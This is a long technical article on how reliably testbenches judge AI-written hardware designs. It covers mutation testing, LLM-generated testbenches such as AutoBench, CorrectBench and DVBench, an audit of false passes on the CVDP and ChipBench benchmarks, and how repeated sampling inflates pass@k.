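| Mutant | 5 ticks | 15 ticks | 16 ticks |
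|---|---|---|---|
| A: reset sets `q` to 1 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| B: `&&` becomes `\|\|` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| C: `q < 15` becomes `q <= 15` | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| D: `q < 15` becomes `q != 15` | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| E: `q + 1` becomes `q - 1` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Mutation score | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The 5-tick test runs every line, so line coverage is 100%, but it catches only mutant E, which goes from 0 straight to 15 and turns on `full` at the first tick. Mutant A's register is one too high the whole time, but `full` stays at 0, so the error doesn't reach an output. In B and C, the changed condition is evaluated at every tick and gives the same result as the original. The results differ only when `q` is 15 and another tick arrives, which makes both mutants wrap around to 0.

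No test can catch mutant D. A 4-bit register never holds more than 15, so `q < 15` and `q != 15` are the same condition.

The 16-tick test has a perfect mutation score, but it never turns `en` off while the module is counting. If a model left out `en` and wrote `else if (q < 15)`, its design would count at every tick and still pass the test. A mutation operator that deletes part of a condition would have produced this design as a sixth mutant, lowering the score to 4 out of 5. So a mutation score depends on the operators as well as the tests. Condition coverage would also have shown the gap. Leaving `en` off for one tick before the count starts would expose the fault, because `full` would then come on one tick early.

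### Mutants that behave identically

Engineers call a mutant like D an equivalent mutant. If they leave it in the calculation, the best possible score for `fill` is 80%, and someone could waste a lot of time looking for a test that catches D. Changing the checker until it rejects D would be worse, because the checker would then also reject correct designs.

For software, no program can find all the equivalent mutants. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) point out in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that a method for automatically generating a test set that exposes every non-equivalent mutant would also decide whether two programs are equivalent. One could compare a program with a mutant by running both on the generated tests. But equivalence is undecidable in most programming languages of interest.

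A circuit has a finite number of states, so a program could in principle always determine whether a mutant is equivalent to the reference. For small modules, an equivalence checker can often do this quickly. A mutant that differs from the reference only on forbidden inputs also counts as equivalent.

Just and colleagues didn't remove equivalent mutants, and they acknowledge that their scores may be too low as a result. This made little difference to their study because they were comparing test suites on the same mutants, but it could seriously mislead someone who read a score of 80% as a false-pass rate of 20%.

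### From mutants to real mistakes

Mutation analysis is useful only if a testbench that catches mutants also catches the mistakes designers make. The researchers who developed it in the 1970s made two assumptions to connect mutants to real mistakes.

Budd and colleagues call one of them the competent programmer hypothesis: a competent programmer's code is either correct or close to a correct program. Let $P$ be the program under test, $f$ the function that it should compute, $D$ the set of test inputs and $\Phi$ the set of programs close to $P$. The tests have to satisfy two requirements:

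- $P(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$.
- Every program in $\Phi$ either computes the same function as $P$ or gives a different output from $P$ on some $x$ in $D$.

Suppose $P$ is wrong. By hypothesis, $\Phi$ contains a correct program $Q$. Since $Q$ and $P$ compute different functions, the tests include some $x$ with $Q(x) \ne P(x)$. But $Q$ is correct, so $Q(x) = f(x)$, and $P$ passed the tests, so $P(x) = f(x)$ too. This is a contradiction, so $P$ is correct.

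The proof is valid, but $\Phi$ is much too large to try in practice because it includes programs with several changes at once. The other assumption is the coupling effect. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) named it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* after observing that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. If it holds, engineers need to try only the mutants with a single change.

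The coupling effect can fail badly. Budd and colleagues give an example of two small programs that each read four yes/no values. One takes an action if the first and third values match, and the other takes it if the second and fourth match. Their mutants of the first program each make one of its rules depend on an additional value. The eight inputs with an even number of yeses are enough to catch all of these mutants, but the two programs agree on those eight inputs and disagree on the other eight. A design with the wrong pair of wires connected could therefore pass a test with a perfect mutation score and be wrong on half of all inputs. Ten random inputs would catch the mistake 99.9% of the time.

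Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect on 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They counted a fault as coupled to mutants if a test that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the developers' other tests had missed. By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants. Of the other 95 faults, 32 would have needed stronger or additional mutation operators, and the researchers saw no obvious operator that would help with the remaining 63, about 18% of the total.

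Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, and this correlation was stronger than the one for statement coverage. Mutation scores are therefore useful, but obvious mutation operators missed roughly one real fault in six, even in code written by experienced developers.

*Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) questions whether mutation operators introduce the kinds of mistakes that programmers make. The competent programmer hypothesis, which researchers often cite in reply, doesn't answer this question, because it holds only that the code is close to correct. A program could be one small change away from correct and still have a mistake that no operator makes.

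### When the author misunderstood the task

Budd and colleagues assume that the programmer had a "good understanding of the task". That assumption may not hold when a language model writes a circuit from a few paragraphs of English, and the result can be a well-written circuit that differs from the one intended.

Benchmark authors also use mutation analysis differently from its inventors. They mutate the reference and then use the tests on candidates that someone else wrote. The proof applies only if every wrong candidate is close to the reference, but even a correct candidate can have completely different code. For example, a model could write `fill` to count down from 15 and turn on `full` at 0. If the model started the count at 14 by mistake, the circuit would happen to behave exactly like mutant A despite its different code, but other mistakes in the same design might not match any mutant.

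Some misreadings of the specification produce designs that differ only slightly from the reference. In the detector for two consecutive 1s, changing the destination of a single transition produces the faulty version that starts over after each pair. Mutation analysis can therefore reveal that a testbench never tries three 1s in a row, even if its author never considered that case.

Mutation works here because the reference has code for the case that the model misread. Ordinary mutation operators are less likely to turn a synchronous reset into an asynchronous one, because that requires adding a signal to the list of events that trigger the block. A person who knows that models confuse the two kinds of reset can write this mutant by hand.

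A more direct check uses wrong designs that a model produced. *AutoBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first compared testbenches written by GPT-4 Turbo with trusted ones on mutants, then repeated the comparison on designs that GPT-4 Turbo had written from the specifications. The testbenches did about as well on these designs as on the mutants, or slightly better.

This result is encouraging, because a model that misread a specification the same way twice would produce a testbench that accepts its own mistake. But the 156 problems were the short exercises from VerilogEval, which leave less room for misreading than a long specification. A testbench can also score well by accepting correct designs and rejecting badly broken ones, so the result doesn't show how well the testbench handles designs that are almost right.

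### One correct design is not enough

A testbench that accepts the reference can still reject other correct designs. If the specification doesn't fix a multiplier's delay, a checker that reads the result after exactly three cycles will accept a three-cycle reference but reject a correct design that takes four. A checker for `fill` that reads the module's internal register `q` would accept the reference but reject the version that counts down.

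One accepted design is hardly any evidence that a testbench accepts correct designs in general. A testbench that rejected 90% of correct designs would still accept a randomly chosen one 10% of the time. The reference design is even weaker evidence than a random one, because the author probably adjusted the testbench until the reference passed. If the testbench accepts 30 independently written correct designs, its false-reject rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

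The known-good designs need to differ in ways the specification allows: how they store their state, how many cycles they take, and what they output when the specification leaves the value open. Equivalent mutants are also known to be good, but they are too similar to the reference to add much. An equivalence checker can confirm the designs that share the reference's timing, but an engineer may have to compare the others with the specification.

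### AutoBench and CorrectBench

AutoBench uses a language model to write testbenches from a specification. The model first lists the situations to test, then writes Verilog code that applies the inputs and a Python program that computes the expected outputs and checks the design's outputs against them. Qiu and colleagues did not give the model the design under test because they were concerned that mistakes in the design could mislead it.

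One study grades a generated testbench on whether it compiles, whether it accepts the reference design, and whether it gives the same verdict as a trusted testbench on at least 80% of a set of mutants. The mutants, usually ten, are altered versions of the reference made by a language model. The study points out that a testbench that reports a pass for every design, without checking any signals, would always meet the first two criteria.

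Whether a testbench accepts the reference design can be a misleading measure of its quality. With ten attempts per problem, asking GPT-4 Turbo directly for a testbench produced at least one that accepted the reference on 93% of the problems, compared with 88% for AutoBench. On the mutant test, AutoBench did better, with 77% compared with 65% for the direct request. The directly requested testbenches accepted the reference more often partly because they checked less.

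*CorrectBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a way for the system to judge its own testbenches without a reference design. The model writes 20 designs from the specification, any of which may be wrong, and the system runs the testbench on all of them. If at least 70% of the designs disagree with the testbench in any one situation, the system treats the testbench as probably wrong and tries to correct it. But if more than 25% of the designs agree with the testbench in every situation, the system accepts it anyway.

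The method relies on the designs making different mistakes, but an ambiguous specification may lead them to make the same one. If at least six of 20 working designs share the testbench's misreading, the system accepts the testbench. The method correctly judged 88.85% of 1,560 testbenches that the researchers had already labelled as right or wrong, so shared mistakes can't have been very common on these problems.

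Zhao and colleagues later ran CorrectBench again with a different model, to compare it with their own system, PRO-V. They also tried a stricter threshold, agreement on all of the mutants:

| Method and model | Accepts the reference | Agrees on 80% of mutants | Agrees on all mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request, GPT-4o | 40.0% | 33.3% | – |
| AutoBench, GPT-4o | 57.1% | 52.2% | – |
| CorrectBench, GPT-4o | 79.5% | 70.1% | – |
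| CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.8% | 71.2% | 55.8% |
| PRO-V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2% | 85.3% | 76.3% |

A testbench can meet the 80% threshold while accepting two wrong designs out of ten. The threshold matters most for circuits with memory, where CorrectBench's score fell from 57% to 28% when the threshold rose from 80% to 100%. About half of the testbenches that met the 80% threshold therefore disagreed with the trusted testbench on at least one mutant.

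Zhao and colleagues report that 82% of the mutants are wrong and 18% are correct. A testbench should accept the correct ones, so the comparison also measures some false rejects. But the labels come from simulation, and some of the "correct" mutants may have faults that the simulation missed. A new testbench that caught one of these faults would lose a point for rejecting that mutant.

When a design fails its testbench, PRO-V also uses a language model to decide which of the two is wrong, based on the design, the testbench and the mismatch. If the model picks the testbench, the system rewrites the testbench until it agrees with the design. Zhao and colleagues report that the model was right 96% of the time, but they measured this only on reference designs. Because those designs are correct, any mismatch comes from an error in the testbench, and a model that picked the testbench every time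 would have scored 100%. If the model also picked the testbench when the design was wrong, the system would rewrite the testbench to accept the bug.

*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a successor, ConfiBench, which combines several testbenches and ignores low-confidence situations. It reportedly does better than AutoBench and CorrectBench, especially on circuits with memory.

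### CodeV-R1: rules instead of a model

Zhu and colleagues used fixed rules to generate a testbench for each of the many thousands of Verilog files on which they trained a model called CodeV-R1. Yosys, a synthesis tool, finds each reference design's inputs, outputs, clocks and resets. The testbench then runs the reference and the candidate side by side on random inputs.

For a circuit without memory, the testbench applies 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. For a circuit with memory and at most one reset, it runs 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles with a proper reset at the start, and another 100 with resets at random times. With several resets, it tries every combination that doesn't conflict. A single mismatch fails the candidate. Each of the 100 sequences starts afresh, so they are much closer to independent tests than one long run would be.

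The researchers measured both kinds of error and compared their testbenches with ones that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had written:

| Trial | Rule-based testbench | Written by DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference tested against itself: wrongly rejected | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Errors injected into circuits with memory: caught | 65% | 40% |

The 0.3% figure probably understates the false-reject rate. The rule-based testbench takes its expected outputs from the reference design, so in this trial it compared two copies of the same code. Zhu and colleagues attribute the few rejections to problems with the simulator and the random inputs. A correct design with a different delay from the reference would presumably fail, but the trial included none.

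The 35% of injected errors that the rule-based testbench missed is more worrying, but it may overstate the false-pass rate. DeepSeek-V3 also injected the errors, under instructions to make them subtle, and Zhu and colleagues don't mention removing changes that had no effect on the circuit's behaviour. If a fifth of the changes had no effect, for instance, the rule-based testbench would have caught 65 of 80 real errors, or 81%. The 40% for DeepSeek-V3's own testbenches may include errors caught by accident, since a testbench that wrongly rejects the reference will probably reject an altered copy of it too.

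If these figures hold for a model's designs and half of those designs are wrong, the formula for $r$, $m$ and $w$ gives the share of passing designs that are wrong as 26% for the rule-based testbench and 39% for DeepSeek-V3's. The real shares are probably lower, because ordinary mistakes tend to affect more inputs than deliberately subtle ones.

### DVBench: ten planted bugs per design

The AutoBench problems are small, and the models in those experiments are two or more generations old. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 95 harder tasks, with designs of 142 to 22,722 lines. In each task, an AI agent gets the specification and a list of the design's inputs and outputs. It can simulate the reference design but can't see its code. It must write a complete testbench in UVM, the framework that most chip companies use.

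A submission succeeds only if it meets all of these requirements:

- The testbench compiles and accepts the reference under three seeds (1, 7 and 42).
- It rejects all ten mutants of the reference.
- Line, condition, branch and toggle coverage are each at least 90%.
- Its reference model, the part that predicts the right outputs, makes no mistakes on a hidden set of inputs.

Each mutant is more elaborate than a changed operator and represents a plausible mistake about a particular requirement. In one, a queue drops a value identical to the previous one, so the testbench has to send the same value twice in a row to expose the bug. In another, an encryption circuit does not restart its counter when a key is reused. Experts reviewed every mutant and removed those equivalent to the reference on all permitted inputs.

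Qian and colleagues tried five models with up to three agent programs each. These are the results for each model with the agent program that suited it best, as percentages of the 95 tasks (except for the average share of mutants):

| Model and agent program | Accepts reference | Average share of mutants caught | Catches all ten | Exact reference model | 90% coverage | Meets every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
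| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 94.7 | 85.8 | 55.8 | 70.5 | 36.8 | 21.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 94.7 | 85.7 | 52.6 | 70.5 | 35.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 93.7 | 80.6 | 43.2 | 71.6 | 35.8 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Code | 96.8 | 83.5 | 46.3 | 58.9 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenCode | 12.6 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 5.3 |

The best agent wrote a testbench that accepted the reference design on 90 of the 95 tasks, but met every requirement on only 20. More submissions failed the coverage requirement than any other. That requirement was achievable, since the researchers included a task only if an expert's testbench had exceeded 90% on all four measures.

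Judging testbenches by coverage often gave a different result from testing them on mutants (designs with planted bugs). The best agent's testbenches reached 90% coverage on 35 tasks, but on ten of those tasks they missed at least one of the ten mutants. On another 28 tasks, its testbenches caught all ten mutants despite coverage below 90%.

Many of the missed mutants could be detected only with a specific kind of input. A network filter should accept packets whose type field is 0x0800, and one mutant changes the last bit of that value. The agent had tested many other types, but none that differed from 0x0800 only in the last bit. In a serial receiver, the agent held each input steady for 64 clock cycles, so a mutant that read the previous cycle's value instead of the current one always produced the same result. More tests of the same kind would not have helped in either case.

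The hidden inputs exposed errors in the testbenches' reference models that the reference design and the mutants had missed. Among the best agent's testbenches, 90 accepted the reference design, but 26 of those had a reference model that made wrong predictions on inputs the agent hadn't chosen. An agent that misunderstands part of a specification may also leave that part out of its tests, so its testbench still accepts the reference design. One submission caught all ten mutants even though its reference model was wrong about how a memory behaves when idle.

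Catching ten mutants out of ten is also limited evidence. Even if the ten were a random sample of realistic bugs, a testbench that misses 26% of such bugs would catch all ten about 5% of the time. The evidence about false rejects is even weaker, because each task has only one reference. Running the reference under three seeds can reveal a checker that wrongly rejects it on some inputs, but a checker that wrongly requires the reference's exact timing would still accept the reference under all three.

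## How often designs that pass are wrong: an audit of two benchmarks

Mutation scores describe faults that researchers planted, not how many wrong designs a model gets past a testbench. The most direct way to find that number is to look for mistakes in designs that passed. Wang and colleagues, from the Belgian research institute imec, did this in November 2026 with designs by their own system, ChipArc, running on the model Kimi K3. At least 31 of the 448 designs that had passed CVDP's testbenches, or about 7%, were wrong. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers had something to compare with for fewer than half of the designs.

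### What CVDP and ChipBench ask for

CVDP's problems resemble the jobs an engineer might get at work. In some, the model must write a new module from a specification or fill in the missing part of an unfinished one. In others, it starts with existing code and must add a feature, fix a bug, combine modules into a larger design, or make the code cleaner or smaller without changing what it does. CVDP also has problems about writing tests and answering questions, but the audit left these out. Pinckney and colleagues offer the problems in two formats. In the non-agentic format, the model gets everything in one prompt. In the agentic format, an AI agent works in a small repository where it can open files and run tools.

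A newer part of the benchmark is harder. According to Si2, a chip-industry group that is adopting CVDP, the June 2026 version added 100 larger problems from more than 40 open-source projects, with bugs planted by hand. ChipArc's "heavy" set, which seems to come from this addition, has 75 tasks, mostly bug fixes, in repositories with a median of 52 RTL files and about 17,000 lines of code.

A CVDP design passes if every part of the task's official test script runs without a failure. Before release, Pinckney and colleagues checked whether each script accepted one known-good design, the hidden reference, and rejected one known-bad design, the code the model starts from. Of the 1,313 original problems, 78 failed this check.

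Each design task in ChipBench is to write a module from a description. Yu and colleagues took the 44 tasks from online coding exercises and open-source processors: 29 modules that stand alone, 6 that use smaller modules, and 9 parts of processors. Scoring works as in VerilogEval, with no mismatches allowed. Wang and colleagues count 45 tasks rather than 44. They dropped two before starting, one because its reference and checker disagreed and the other because its testbench had a syntax error.

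### Finding something to compare with

ChipBench publishes its references, but CVDP keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers. Keeping them private also makes CVDP hard to audit, so Bhadra, who ran mutation tests on another benchmark's testbenches, had to leave it out.

Wang and colleagues found substitutes, which depended on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | What they compared the design with | Tasks |
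|---|---|---|
| Improve code without changing its behaviour | The original code | 39 |
| Fix a bug in a large repository | The open-source project's own file, without the planted bug | 46 |
| Any task that ChipArc had solved in two separate runs | The other passing design | 23 |
| Add a feature or fix a bug | The original code, leaving out the behaviour that the task asked to change | 119 |

The first two substitutes are nearly as good as a reference. Comparing two passing designs is weaker because a difference doesn't show which one is wrong, and a mistake they share produces no difference.

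The last kind of comparison is even more limited. Suppose a task asks the model to add a pause input to a counter. The original counter has no pause, but the new one should behave exactly like it when pause is held off. Comparing the two can show that the model broke existing behavior while adding the pause, but not that it implemented the pause incorrectly.

Only 216 of the 448 designs had something to be compared with, and they weren't a representative sample. Judging by the numbers for the non-agentic tasks, Wang and colleagues had a substitute to compare against for all 123 designs where the model changed working or buggy code, but for none of the 163 where it wrote a module from a specification or completed an unfinished one. There is therefore least evidence about writing new code, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about AI writing hardware.

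### From a difference to a verdict

The researchers compared each design with its reference by bounded model checking and then filtered what they found:

1. The solver looks for different outputs within 20 clock cycles after reset.
2. A second check allows unknown values as well as 0 and 1. This removes differences that exist only because some register never received a starting value.
3. An ordinary simulator has to reproduce the difference.
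4. The researchers read the specification. They count the design as wrong only if the inputs are allowed and the specification defines the output at that moment.

They left out two differences that remained in dispute. To avoid vacuous matches, they accepted a "no difference" result only if the outputs had changed within the 20 cycles.

The solver couldn't handle 34 of the designs in the last row of the table directly, for example because they had two clocks or the original code didn't compile. For these, the researchers used workarounds such as simulating both versions on legal inputs or showing that the model had left the original modules unchanged.

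Wang and colleagues ran two further checks that needed no reference. CVDP normally runs each testbench once, so they reran 399 of the designs under 40 different seeds each. They also measured the testbenches with mutants. Because they lacked CVDP's references, they created up to ten mutants of each of 277 designs that had passed. For 189 of those designs, they could use a solver to determine which of the accepted mutants behaved differently from the original.

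### The number of wrong designs

| Designs | Passed the official tests | Compared with something | Found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP, agentic | 89 | 47 | 4 |
| CVDP, non-agentic | 286 | 123 | 14 |
| CVDP, heavy | 73 | 46 | 13 |
| CVDP total | 448 | 216 | 31 |
| CVDP, second run on 23 of the agentic tasks | 23 | 23 | 3 |
| ChipBench | 39 | 39 | 1 |

The 7% figure counts nearly all the designs without a reference as correct. Of the 31 wrong designs, the seed runs exposed three and the comparisons exposed the other 28, which is 13% of the 216 designs that had a reference.

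The rate was higher still with the closest references. The first three kinds of comparison gave a definite verdict in 71 cases, and 21 of those (30%) revealed a wrong design. Another 37 comparisons were inconclusive, but even if all of those designs were correct, the rate would still be 19%. The 119 comparisons that ignored the requested change seem to account for only about ten wrong designs, which isn't surprising, since a model is most likely to make a mistake in the requested change.

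Most of the comparisons behind the 30% figure involve bug fixes in large repositories or changes to code whose behaviour had to stay exactly the same. A model could do better or worse when writing a short module from scratch, so 30% isn't an estimate for the whole of CVDP either.

All 39 passing designs on ChipBench had a real reference, and only one was wrong. The faulty circuit was meant to detect a pattern in a stream of bits, but it ignored the first bit after reset. With a sample this small, the true error rate among passing designs could be as high as about 12%.

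### Why CVDP's testbenches miss more

CVDP's testbenches rejected 74% of the 1,282 mutants that differed from the original design, compared with 93% of 410 for ChipBench. A mutant that differs only on inputs the specification forbids would not necessarily be wrong, but 39 of the 40 missed CVDP mutants that Wang and colleagues examined also differ on legal inputs.

The audit gives several reasons why testbenches pass incorrect designs. Some testbenches hold each input steady for several cycles, so they never test what happens when it changes quickly. Others test only one of a module's many configurations, or use too few random inputs. Some detect a mismatch and log it but still pass the design.

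Six of CVDP's testbenches cannot fail, including one that compares its Python model with itself. The check before release required each testbench to reject the starting code, which should have removed these six. Perhaps the starting code failed for some other reason, such as not compiling.

A benchmark's average mutation score is a poor guide to the testbench for any one task, because scores vary widely between tasks. One ChipBench task is to design the control registers of a MIPS processor, and its testbench rejected only 35% of the mutants. The numbers that Wang and colleagues report imply that this task accounts for 26 of the 27 mutants that ChipBench missed. In Bhadra's results for RTLLM, 33 of 46 testbenches caught fewer than 95% of the mutants, including three that caught none.

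### Three faults that passed

One stopwatch design passed CVDP, which runs the testbench once, but failed under 21 of the 40 seeds. It had about a 48% chance of passing a single run. Five runs with different seeds would have caught it about 98% of the time.

Running more seeds is an easy way to improve a test, but it can still miss bugs. A design that passes under all 40 seeds could still fail under about 7% of seeds, by the rule of three. A new seed also changes only the random parts of a test, so it won't help if the testbench never creates the situation that exposes the bug.

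One heavy task involved CHERIoT Ibex, an open-source RISC-V core with extra memory protection. The design that passed mishandles many ordinary store instructions, which write to memory at an address computed by adding an offset to the value in a register. Whenever bit 4 of the offset is set, the store causes a trap, meaning the processor abandons the instruction and jumps to its error handler. Bit 4 is worth 16, so stores with offsets of 16 to 31 fail, as do those with offsets of 48 to 63, and so on.

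Half of all possible offsets have this bit set, so ten stores with random offsets would trigger the fault at least once 99.9% of the time. The official test presumably never performs a store with the bit set or doesn't check the result. Another heavy design left the planted bug in place, and its network receiver marks every valid packet as an error. Neither fault is rare, but both designs passed because the testbenches cover only a small part of what the circuits do.

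**A start signal that arrives too soon.** Wang and colleagues found another fault while optimising a small encryption circuit for size and speed. It isn't among the 31. The circuit first checks an RSA key by computing a greatest common divisor (GCD) and then encrypts a number. When it finishes, it goes into a final state, which works roughly like this:

```verilog
DONE: if (!start) state <= IDLE;
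```

The circuit can accept a new job only in `IDLE`. If `start` is 0 when the calculation finishes, the circuit goes to `IDLE` on the next clock tick. But if a new one-cycle `start` pulse arrives while the circuit is still in `DONE`, the circuit stays there because `start` is 1. The pulse is over by the time the circuit reaches `IDLE`, so the new job never begins. The signals that report a finished calculation also stay on, so the rest of the chip could easily mistake the old result for the new one.

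The official testbench uses a few handwritten timings that always leave several cycles between jobs, so it never sends a pulse at the wrong moment under any seed. A separate set of 24 tests also missed the fault. Bounded model checking found it with a 12-step sequence, and an eight-line change fixed it.

### Turning counterexamples into tests

A solver's counterexample supplies most of what a test needs, because it includes the inputs that expose the fault. For each wrong design, Wang and colleagues wrote a short input sequence that follows the specification and triggers the error. They ran the reference on the same sequence to get the expected outputs, so nobody had to work them out by hand, and kept only the outputs that the specification defines.

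The auditors then added the new test to the official ones and reran the reference design and the wrong design. They counted the new test as confirmed if the reference passed every test and the wrong design passed the original tests but failed the new one. Where no suitable reference existed, they made one by fixing only the bug in the wrong design.

This worked for 25 of the 34 wrong CVDP designs, counting the three from the second run. The tests are between 3 and 39 cycles long, so the original testbenches didn't miss these faults for lack of simulation time. The other nine designs were out of reach:

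| Obstacle | Wrong designs |
|---|---|
| The method handles only one ordinary clock and a single build of the design, and the task needs something else | 5 |
| The testbench can't apply the inputs, in one case because the fault takes about 90,000 cycles to appear | 2 |
| The official testbench is itself faulty | 2 |

A test made from one counterexample might catch only the fault it came from. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this on the ChipBench task with the weak testbench. They split the 26 mutants that the testbench had missed into two groups, built tests from one group and ran them on the other. The tests caught 24 of the 26, so at least on this task they also catch faults they weren't built from. However, all these mutants are small changes to the same reference, and a model's mistakes may be less alike.

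The researchers released 14 of the CVDP tests, along with new testbenches for two ChipBench tasks, as an optional evaluation hidden from the agents. They held back two other CVDP tests that require a particular delay where the specification leaves it open, which would have turned some false passes into false rejects.

### How the scores changed

Wang and colleagues scored the earlier runs again, requiring designs to pass the new tests as well. For comparison, they included ACE-RTL and MAGE, two other systems that write and repair RTL:

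| Tasks | System | Official tests | With the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDP, agentic (92) | ChipArc | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| CVDP, agentic (92) | ACE-RTL | 83.3 | 82.7 |
| CVDP, agentic (92) | MAGE | 80.7 | 79.7 |
| CVDP, non-agentic (302) | ChipArc | 286 | 275 |
| CVDP, heavy (75) | ChipArc | 73 | 64 |

The agentic scores are averages over three runs. On the heavy tasks, the pass rate falls from 97% to 85%. If the researchers had also subtracted the wrong designs that their tests couldn't reach, the last two scores would be 272 and 60.

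The drops in the last two rows were inevitable because the researchers built 11 tests from wrong non-agentic designs and 9 from wrong heavy designs, then applied them to the same designs. The changes for ACE-RTL and MAGE are more informative because the tests came from ChipArc's failures. Over three runs, ACE-RTL lost two passes and MAGE lost three, so other systems make some of the same mistakes.

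The ranking didn't change, but this is weak evidence that false passes don't affect rankings. Only three of the new tests apply to the agentic tasks, so ChipArc could lose at most three passes per run. It led ACE-RTL by more than five, so it would have stayed first regardless. The tests could have swapped ACE-RTL and MAGE, but they didn't.

False passes could matter more when systems have similar pass rates. NVIDIA reports average pass rates of 92.1%, 95.2% and 97.1% for three models run inside ACE-RTL on nine categories of CVDP. The top two are less than two points apart, so the leader could be ahead only because its wrong designs pass slightly more often.

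No ChipBench score changed, because none of the compared runs had solved the task that had the weak testbench. The faulty pattern detector came from an earlier run outside the comparison.

### Limits of the audit

The same group built ChipArc, judged its designs and wrote the new tests. They had little reason to exaggerate the number of wrong designs, since each one counts against their own system, but they could have been too lenient. The verdicts also depend on how they read each specification, and another team might judge some designs differently.

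Two of the 31 are less certain or less serious than the rest, and excluding them leaves 29. Wang and colleagues are only moderately confident that one design, from the seed runs, is faulty. The other is a processor that sometimes discards work it has started and redoes it, which slows it down but doesn't give wrong results.

The audit probably missed more wrong designs than this. A 20-cycle search would miss slow faults like the tick counter's. Most of the designs without a reference got only the seed runs, which repeat the official checks with different random inputs and so miss the same kinds of fault. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their counts as lower bounds for their own runs, not as estimates for other systems.

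### Why the rate doesn't carry over

A different model would make different mistakes, and the same testbench might catch more or fewer of them, as the wide spread between models on RealBench suggests. Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, report that HORIZON, running on GPT-5.3, passed every task in ChipBench and nine CVDP categories except one ChipBench task that they consider defective. Although 7% of ChipArc's designs are faulty, the rate for HORIZON's could be much lower or several times higher.

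The share of passing designs that are wrong also depends on how hard the tasks are, even if the testbenches are equally good. If the testbenches pass 5% of wrong designs and reject no correct ones, with one attempt per design, about 0.2% of the passes are wrong when 97% of designs pass, but 26% are wrong when only 16.6% pass.

Pass rates this far apart exist today. In October 2026, NVIDIA and the startup ChipAgents released a chip-design benchmark on which the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. Someone would have to check the agent's passing designs to find out how many are wrong, because neither that score nor ChipArc's 7% measures this.

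## When designs are selected or trained on the test result

Passing a testbench is weaker evidence that a design is correct if 19 other designs from the same model failed it. The failures suggest that the task is hard for the model, so the design that passed is more likely to be wrong too. Systems that write RTL often keep only the design that passed. Some also repair a design until it passes, and others use the test results to train the model.

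### The same testbench, a weaker model

Let $c$ be the share of a model's candidates that are correct and $m$, as before, the chance that the testbench accepts a wrong one. Assume for simplicity that it accepts every correct design. With $w = 1-c$ and $r = 0$, the earlier formula for the share of passing designs that are wrong becomes

$$\frac{(1-c)m}{c + (1-c)m}.$$

The same testbench gives very different results for different values of $c$:

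| Correct candidates | Passes that are wrong, $m$ = 10% | Passes that are wrong, $m$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 20% | 29% | 4% |
| 5% | 66% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |

A testbench that accepts every correct design and rejects 90% of wrong ones works fairly well for a model that is right half the time, since only about 9% of the designs that pass are wrong. If the model is right only 5% of the time, about two thirds of the designs that pass are wrong. To bring that back down to 9%, the testbench would have to accept only about one in 190 wrong designs.

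### Generating candidates until one passes

Now take a task that the model can never solve, so $c = 0$. If each wrong candidate has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

A benchmark that allows 20 attempts will therefore probably count the task as solved. This inflates pass@k, and the inflation grows with $k$. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks, of which the model always solves 60 and never solves the other 40:

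| Attempts per task | Tasks with a pass | Tasks with only wrong passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 76 | 16 |
| 20 | 95 | 35 |

The model can solve 60 tasks in every row. At pass@1 about 6% of the successes are false, and at pass@20 it is 37%.

On tasks that the model sometimes solves, extra attempts do produce more correct designs, but only up to a limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that generates $N$ candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. If $s = c + (1-c)m$ is the chance that a candidate passes, the system submits a correct design with probability

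$$\frac{c}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

The part in parentheses is the chance that at least one design passes, and $c/s$ is the share of passing designs that are correct. With $c$ = 5% and $m$ = 10%, going from one attempt to 20 raises the chance of submitting a correct design from 5% to 33%, and the chance of submitting a wrong one from 9.5% to 63%. Even with unlimited attempts, the system would submit a correct design only 34% of the time, so a better model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt would be more reliable however many attempts the weaker system makes.

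Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit on Python problems. They generated at least 200 solutions per problem on one benchmark, kept those that passed its ordinary tests, and ran them on a much larger set of tests. Passing solutions from weaker models were more often wrong, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries.

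The share of wrong solutions among those that passed also rose with the number of attempts. A model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. On any one problem the share should stay the same, since each attempt is like the last. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the four models they compared did best with at most five attempts, even if computing was free. The models are old and the programs are in Python, but the argument depends on neither.

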